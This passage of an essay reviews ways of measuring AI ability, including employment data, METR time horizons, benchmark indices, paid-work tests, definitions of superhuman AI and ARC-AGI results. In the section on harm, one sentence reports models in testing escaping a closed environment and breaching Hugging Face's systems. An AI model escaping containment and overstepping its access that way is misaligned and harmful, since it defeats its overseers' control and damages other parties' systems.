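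Studies from 2026 differ on how much AI has affected employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as one would expect if something else caused at least part of the decline.

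These results are compatible, because AI could be reducing the hiring of beginners while established workers keep their jobs, and the effect could be larger in some countries than in others. But the results do not show how capable the models are. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. Nobody could have inferred the model's mathematical ability from the hiring figures, or predicted those figures from its score.

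Productivity is just as hard to interpret. Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of AGI research, said that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself but did it faster, so he got more done (reported by Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Scientific American, September 2026). One person's experience is weak evidence about a whole economy, and a large time saving on one task can be small when averaged over a whole job. If an office worker spends a tenth of her week on forms and AI halves that time, she saves 5 per cent of her week. Her output rises by about 5 per cent if she fills the time with equally productive work, and not at all if she spends it waiting for a colleague's approval.

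### Prices that fall as AI improves

Another problem with measuring ability by the value of work is that successful automation can make that work cheap. Suppose an economy has two tasks, A and B, which earn 60 and 40. If AI outperforms people at A but not at B, it outperforms them at 60 per cent of work by value, which meets a cutoff of "most".

Companies then automate A, and competition cuts its price to a tenth. If customers buy the same amount as before, A now earns 6 and B still earns 40. The same AI, with the same abilities, wins 6 out of 46, or 13 per cent. It no longer counts as AGI, and the reason is that it did A so cheaply. (If the lower price led customers to buy ten times as much of A, its earnings would return to 60 and the AI's share would not change.)

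An evaluator can correct this by valuing every task at the prices of a fixed base year. Task A then keeps its weight of 60, and the AI's share stays at 60 per cent. But the weights become out of date. For example, people might later start paying 54 for a new task, C, which AI does badly.

| Situation | A | B | C | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | – | 60% |
| After automation, current prices | 6 | 40 | – | 13% |
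| After automation, base-year prices | 60 | 40 | – | 60% |
| After C appears, current prices | 6 | 40 | 54 | 6% |
| After C appears, base-year prices | 60 | 40 | Not counted | 60% |

At base-year prices, the AI still does most of the valuable work, although people now spend 94 per cent of their money on things it does badly. With weights from 1800, when most workers farmed, a tractor and a combine harvester might appear to have automated most of the economy. Updating the weights brings back the original problem, but an evaluator who never updates them will eventually measure ability at jobs that few people still pay for. The result can therefore depend on the base year, which OpenAI's charter does not specify.

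Growth figures have the same weakness. If automation doubles the output of A, total output rises by 60 per cent at the old prices but by only 13 per cent at the new ones. Many statistical agencies update their price weights regularly, so even large advances in A would soon add little to measured growth, and B would limit the total. In a related pattern, known as Baumol's cost disease, sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending.

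### Harm outside the output figures

Gross domestic product measures production, and many harms do not clearly affect it. If criminals use AI to steal medical records, the patients' loss of privacy does not reduce output, while the hospital's payments to a security firm may add to it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped a closed environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach was direct evidence that the models had an ability that could do damage, regardless of any profit or growth they had produced.

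A growth-based definition could make an exception and also count a catastrophe as transformative. That might help a forecaster settle a bet, but a company could not use it to decide when to add safeguards. The exception could also mislead. A person might cause a catastrophe with a narrow tool that did one dangerous task well, so a very large effect does not prove that the system behind it was superhuman in general.

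### When late evidence is good enough

Economic effects still have advantages over tests. They are hard to fake for long, because customers eventually stop paying for a system that fails at their work. Test scores can depend heavily on the software around a model. Franzen notes that Nvidia reported a perfect score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, after building elaborate software of this kind. Profits can also mislead, but companies have to earn them while dealing with incomplete files, legal restrictions and impatient customers, which most tests leave out.

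Effects also matter in themselves. A government needs to know whether translators are losing their jobs, and it can count those jobs without settling whether the software understands French or is intelligent. The researchers Musser interviewed disagree about such questions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with language models, because learning to predict text gave them open-ended abilities. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data.

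Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to making economic value the goal of AI research because doing so reduces social and scientific questions to economic ones. The objection is weaker when the question is itself economic, as with taxes, unemployment support and competition policy.

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on what happens in the meantime. A government could promise retraining grants once young people's employment in exposed occupations had stayed 10 per cent below that in comparable occupations for two quarters. If the figures arrived six months late, some people would wait six months longer for help, but the government could partly make up for that harm. If a company waited for economic losses before restricting a model that could break into banks, attackers might have six months to use it. The company could treat a sudden rise in fraud as a reason to repeat its tests, but not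 the absence of a rise as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

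## Can task tests measure ability beyond the human level?

A company can get test results within weeks, long before a model affects the economy. But people usually write the tasks, do them first to find out how hard they are, and decide which answers are right. This works well while the model is worse than those people at the tasks. Once it is better, they may run out of tasks that it can't do, or be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

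### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known task measure is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to 13 AI models. Some tasks took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and others took hours, such as speeding up a program that tests trading strategies.

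METR finds this length by fitting a curve to the results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever the value of β. A computer searches for the *h* and β that best match the model's record, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

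Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and β is 0.86. That value makes the 80% horizon a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

| Time a person needs | Model's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 36% |
| 100 hours | 12% |

A horizon of 10 hours refers to tasks that take people 10 hours. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50 per cent figure is an average, and success varies widely between tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

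The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge, as a new freelancer would. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on some jobs from METR's own software projects. A job that takes a contractor 10 hours might take a maintainer half an hour to two hours, so the choice of people to time can change a measured time horizon as much as several generations of models do.

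At least one person had completed each task in the original set. A model that solved them all would have shown that it could do what those people did, probably faster, but the set contained no tasks that only a superhuman system could complete.

### When models solve the longest tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, came close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had grown to about 230 tasks by then, but only 19 took people more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least once and four reliably.

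*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval is wide because METR can't put an upper limit on a model's ability without tasks that the model fails. The model now fails so few tasks that each long task has a large effect on the estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The better record lowered the estimate because the failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve,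 and a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent success at a longer task length.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore better established than any one model's horizon, but a rule with a fixed cutoff depends on the horizon.

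The steps along the time-horizon scale are also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

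By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, and METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few good programmers can spare a month.

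METR released a new version of its task tests in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR kept the time horizon but added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which it had to estimate some of the human completion times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

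### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Another way to avoid running out of hard tasks is to combine many benchmarks, so that new ones can take over when models have mastered the old ones. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues describe it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025):

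expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer estimates all these numbers together from a large table of scores, so two models can get comparable ratings without being tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models have been tested on both benchmarks.

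Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By its figures, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at the end of 2025 with a score of 154 (interval 151.5 to 158.4). The top score had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the pace at Anthropic has doubled again since October 2025.

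These figures don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was better than people, because the scale includes no human scores. Epoch could add them by having people take enough of the same benchmarks, but it would have to decide whom to recruit.

The index also becomes less precise when the available benchmarks are too easy. If α is 1, a model 4 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2 per cent, and one 5 units above it should score 99.3 per cent. On a test of 200 questions, that is a difference of about two questions, which errors in the answer key can easily hide. Lee notes that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, and that the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent on it since 2024.

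### Tests on paid work

Two tests from autumn 2025 compare AI with people on samples of paid work. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks typical of 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a person's in blind comparisons. The work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person's in 47.6 per cent of them. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including animation and architectural design. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects.

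The gap came largely from differences in the kind of work sampled. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while Remote Labor Index projects took people about 29 hours on average and often required unusual file types. In the same season, the claim that AI could match professionals at paid work was nearly right for GDPval tasks but badly wrong for Remote Labor Index projects.

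Both measures also have a ceiling. The Remote Labor Index scores a design far better than the freelancer's the same as one that is only equally good. If experts in GDPval preferred the AI's work every time, that would show that the AI did better than the people in the comparison, but not by how much, or whether it did better than the best people in the occupation.

### Better than whom?

Suppose reviewers search a large program for security flaws. An average adult finds none, a typical professional finds 6, the best expert finds 12, and a team of specialists finds 25. An AI that finds 15 is superhuman compared with any individual but not with the team.

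Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use both ends of this range. They define AGI as a system that matches the median person on most mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all of them. They also point out that the human standard keeps rising because people get better tools. At the extreme, people could build a superintelligence and use it to do the task, so no AI could ever outperform them. The comparison therefore has to specify which technology people may use.

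A task test also needs a rule for what counts as one AI. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Genewein and colleagues would count all the agents as one system, since they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies. A test that compared all of them with one mathematician would compare a team with an individual.

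### Four definitions as tests

Some definitions are exact enough to show what a test would involve. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, defines a milestone called the "superhuman coder". To reach it, a company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. Each agent must also do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast, on average, as the company's best engineer. The company could test the agents' speed by giving them and the engineer the same fifty jobs and comparing the times. An outsider would need access to the company's code, staff and computing records. The definition doesn't cover deciding which experiments to run, so a superhuman coder could still be a poor researcher.

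Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms a person in at least one game, is never outperformed in any, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average. The games have two players, who can both see every move. Because the claim that an AI is superhuman covers every such game, a single game in which the person reliably earns more would refute it, but nothing could prove it.

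Ismail then proves that no AI can meet this definition if the person plays rationally and can read the AI's code, while the AI can't predict the person. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or let the prize grow, and whoever stops gets the larger share. A person who has read the code knows when the AI will stop and can stop just before it. An AI that stopped immediately would avoid this, but it would earn much less than ordinary players do, so experts would judge its play below average. The AI would fail more because the person can read its code than because it lacks ability.

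A fixed statistical margin is easier to apply. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) requires a superintelligent AI to beat groups of experts in every family of tasks by, for example, two standard errors. The AI must also meet conditions on cost, coordination and self-improvement. But the standard error shrinks as evaluators add tasks. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the differences between the AI and the experts have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks, the AI needs an average lead of 0.04. With 2,500, it needs only 0.004, which may be too small to matter in practice. Evaluators can prevent this by also requiring a minimum lead.

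*From AGI to ASI* sets the most demanding standard. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If 20,000 experts each cost $100,000 a year, the human side of one ten-year trial would cost $20 billion.

A more practical substitute is to compare the AI with what research fields have already achieved. If it often fails at things those fields had achieved by 2010, it does not meet the standard. Success is harder to interpret, because the AI probably read about those achievements during training. Success on problems that remained unsolved is better evidence, but few fields have ever put tens of thousands of coordinated experts on one problem, so a group that large might have solved them too.

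| Definition | Comparator | What would refute the claim | Could anyone run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | The company's best engineer | An average speed-up below 30, or too few agents | Yes, but probably only the company |
| Never outperformed (Ismail) | A rational person | One game in which the person reliably does better | Only to refute the claim |
| Statistical margin (Chojecki) | Groups of experts under the same limits | One family of tasks without the margin | Yes, for a fixed list of tasks |
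| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts for ten years | Repeated failure at what real fields have achieved | Not directly |

### Grading work that people can't judge

Even with a good comparator, evaluators may be unable to grade the AI's answers. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can do the grading. Given a theorem and a proof in a formal language, it checks whether every step follows from fixed rules. It works equally well on a proof that no mathematician understands. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026 that AI helped to produce, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Both proofs have computer-checked versions.

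People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof in November that this can happen with no outside force. Lean can confirm both proofs, but a reader has to notice that they prove different things. Fortunately, a statement is usually much shorter and easier to understand than its proof.

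Proofs like these are superhuman achievements at single tasks, but they don't establish a system's general level. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI reported in October that a model had solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about 9 per cent, mostly with a single prompt. The failures show how uneven the successes were, but not that people are better, since nobody had solved those problems either. Only about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, so mathematicians have to read many of the others themselves.

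Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker, but evaluators can sometimes measure what an answer leads to. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for research judgement, using eight open-ended AI research tasks and 24 human experts. Human and AI participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, which kept differences in programming skill out of the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best human attempt on each task. At that ratio, a result that took the best expert 230 hours of computing would take the model 100 hours.

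The human side was strong because it combined the best attempt on each of the eight tasks. The result is good evidence that the model chose experiments better than these experts did. But it covers only eight tasks, and the computing used provided a score for each. Many research decisions, such as choosing which question is worth years of work, have no such score.

This may be why models look better on TasteVal than on METR's open-ended tasks, where people judged the models' test designs. When human judges reject a design, either it is bad or they have missed its value. Here the design is more likely to be bad, since a useful test should be one METR's staff can use. METR could check by running a random sample of the rejected designs. The problem is worse if evaluators treat human opinion as the correct answer, because a model that scores arguments differently from the experts then loses marks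 even if its judgement is better than theirs.

### A halt at a two-month horizon

One proposed safety rule would halt AI development when a model's time horizon reaches two months. This is more precise than a promise to stop at superintelligence because it specifies a quantity and a cutoff. Everyone can agree that a model with a 12-minute horizon is below it. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, so the cutoff would be 334 hours.

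The rule would still have to specify a success rate. If 80% horizons stay about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 334 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 67. The 80% horizon would have to double another 2.3 times to reach two months. Newsroom America gives the doubling time as four months, so a halt based on the 80% horizon would come about nine months later than one based on the 50% horizon.

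It would also have to say how to treat uncertainty. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 0.44 to 5.5 times the central estimate. If later intervals were equally wide in proportion, the halt could come at very different points:

| Halt when | Central estimate at that point |
|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval reaches 334 hours | 61 hours |
| The central estimate reaches 334 hours | 334 hours |
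| The lower end of the interval reaches 334 hours | 756 hours |

The first and last are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months at the same pace. METR may not be able to measure horizons this long. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* thought it plausible that in 2027 METR would be able to tell whether AI was making research go ten times as fast, but not whether a model's horizon was above 200 hours.

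Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not prove a connection with danger, because the horizon is estimated for a mix of mainly software tasks with clear instructions. A model could reach a horizon of two months by building large programs and still be unable to deceive a bank's staff or run a laboratory. Another could be dangerous at a much shorter horizon if the hardest part of an attack took an expert only a day. Attackers can also try more than once. In the example above, a model with a horizon of 10 hours has a 12 per cent chance of completing a 100-hour task, so ten independent attempts would give it a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, as GPT-5 did.

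Two months could also be too late. Cotra observes that people can divide a long project, such as a month of programming, more easily than a short one, such as fixing a bug. She suggests that once AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, groups of them might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. But if it worked for the projects that worry safety researchers, a model could become dangerous at that level, when the rule would still allow its developer to continue.

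## Can internal competences be tested?

Task tests can't include tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Competence measures are meant to fill this gap, since a system that reasons and remembers well should succeed at any task that needs reasoning and memory. But evaluators can only infer a competence from behaviour on some tasks, so they need a way to check the inference.

### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

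*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built that theory from a century of test results, mainly using factor analysis, which identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at recalling word lists are also good at recalling stories, but no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, a psychologist may infer that memory and spatial ability are separate.

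Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | Infer a sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
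| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Read, write and calculate quickly | 3% | 3% |
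| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has weighted parts. For storing long-term memories, for example, a model can earn 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. Graders award the points by hand. They have no fixed set of questions, so they can use the best tests available at the time, and a developer can't simply train a model on the answers. But two graders may reach different totals for the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable, so a safety policy that used these totals would have to name the grader.

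In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only these two models. They predicted in their 2025 paper that no AI was likely to reach 100 per cent within a year, but the site has no later scores to check this prediction against.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that has full marks for nine abilities but can't store memories, and would still score 90 per cent. They compare this to amnesia and advise evaluators to publish all ten scores with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. Adding up the scores doesn't fit that comparison, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.

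Taking the lowest score would fit better. The forgetful system would then get zero, but so would GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the measure would show none of the progress between them. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is a compromise. A system that scores 10 per cent on storing memories and 100 per cent on everything else has an ordinary average of 91 per cent and a geometric mean of 79 per cent. The best rule depends on the purpose, because a model can answer one dangerous question about a virus without lasting memory but would need it to replace a scientist for a year.

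### Do machines have the same abilities as people?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities vary among people, and psychologists such as Canivez and Youngstrom (2019) have challenged it even for that purpose. An examiner can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to correlate. Someone who can solve calculus problems can almost always remember what she did yesterday. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, so it would have been wrong to infer from its mathematics that it could remember.

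A test can also measure different things in people and machines. Repeating a list of seven digits tests how much a person can hold in mind, but a language model still has the digits in its input and can copy them.

Researchers can check whether abilities group the same way in models as in people by giving many tests to many models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the results of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do. But tests of knowledge formed one group with tests of reading and writing, although the human theory separates them. Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three groups, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These results support the idea that models have broad abilities, but not that they have the same ten as people.

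Two abilities can also rise together even if they have nothing in common inside the model, because larger models with more training usually do better at nearly everything. An experiment would be better evidence than a correlation. Researchers could train a model to remember stories, then test it on recalling word lists and rotating shapes. If "memory" is one ability in that model, its recall of word lists should improve more than its shape rotation. If only its recall of stories improves, a single memory score would be misleading.

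### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, avoids a list of human abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which compares the skill a system reaches with the knowledge and practice it needed to get there. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

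The difficulty of generalising is how much the task differs from what the system has practised. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 1,000 games and the other after 10 million. A task measure rates them equally, while Chollet's definition rates the first far higher. His full formula measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. Nobody can calculate these lengths in general, so testing the definition requires a substitute for them.

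ARC-AGI-1, the first substitute, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles and that the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5 per cent. ARC-AGI-2 followed with harder puzzles, and the 2025 winner solved 24 per cent of them. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5 per cent on the first set and 95.8 per cent on the second by November 2026.

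Some of this progress may come from practice. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. The Foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also noted that developers could have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. A high score after such practice would show skill at ARC puzzles but would be weak evidence of how efficiently the model learns.

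ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of moves the player needs with the number people needed. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, but trying things at random lowers it by using up moves. The Foundation decided in advance that, to succeed, an AI must match human efficiency, on average, on private games it has never seen. At release, the leading models scored below 1 per cent.

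The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, which makes the standard harder than it may sound. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

In September, GPT-6 Astra met the standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating AI from people even after AI could finish the games. Unlike most claims about competence, this expectation was specific enough to be clearly disproved, and ARC Prize acknowledged that it had been wrong.

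Even so, the test measures less than Chollet's definition covers, because it counts moves in the new game but not the training that came before. If each needed 50 moves, a model that had practised on millions of other games would get the same score as a child who had never played one. Keeping the games private and unusual reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person does, and it does not call Astra AGI. It had said at the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. That is reasonable, because a system could learn these games quickly and still be slow to learn plumbing or diplomacy, but the same objection could be made after any success. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the remaining gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) says that a fourth version,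 planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. To make their claim testable, people who say that AI still learns less efficiently than humans therefore have to name the skill and the human result to beat before the next model arrives.

### The same model with and without its memory

A low score does not always mean that a competence is missing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examined 160 recordings of two models that had scored below 0.5%. It attributed their failures to how they reasoned. For example, a model might understand what one move did but misunderstand the game as a whole.

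OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found another cause. ARC Prize's standard test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model had to work out the game again each turn, while human players could remember their earlier thinking. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise older material, without changing the model itself, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

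Other software raised scores further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached about 99 per cent. Rerunning low-scoring games with the stronger model and keeping the better result raised that score slightly.

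Newer models still do much better when they can keep their reasoning:

| Model | Standard setup | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both a standard score, which measures how well a model manages with only the notes it chooses to write, and a higher score, which measures what people can get from it with its developer's software. A safety policy should use the higher score, since attackers will not choose the weaker setup. Outsiders can also build good software. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard with a compressed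 open model on a single graphics card, and attributed the result to a combination of many design and training choices.

These scores measure a model and its software together, which complicates any claim about what is "inside". Hendrycks and colleagues would describe some of the software as a "capability contortion", a way of using strength in one area to hide weakness in another. They argue that feeding a model ever longer records takes a lot of computation and will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Evaluators could test the prediction of failure by teaching a system new facts every day for a month, contradicting some of the earlier ones, and comparing its recall with that of people who had the same lessons. If a file of notes worked as well as human memory, calling it a contortion would no longer change what anyone should expect the system to do.

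### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple, set off a public argument in June 2025 about whether AI models really reason. The paper tested "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

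Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. Near the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to think for less time, though they had room to continue. Giving them a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had basic limits in reasoning and did not apply explicit procedures consistently.

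Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with the model Claude Opus, partly as a joke. He pointed out that the tests required models to list every move, and that long solutions would not fit within their output limits. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, they wrote it correctly. He also noticed that the Apple team had marked models wrong on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and a boat that holds three can't carry six or more pairs across.

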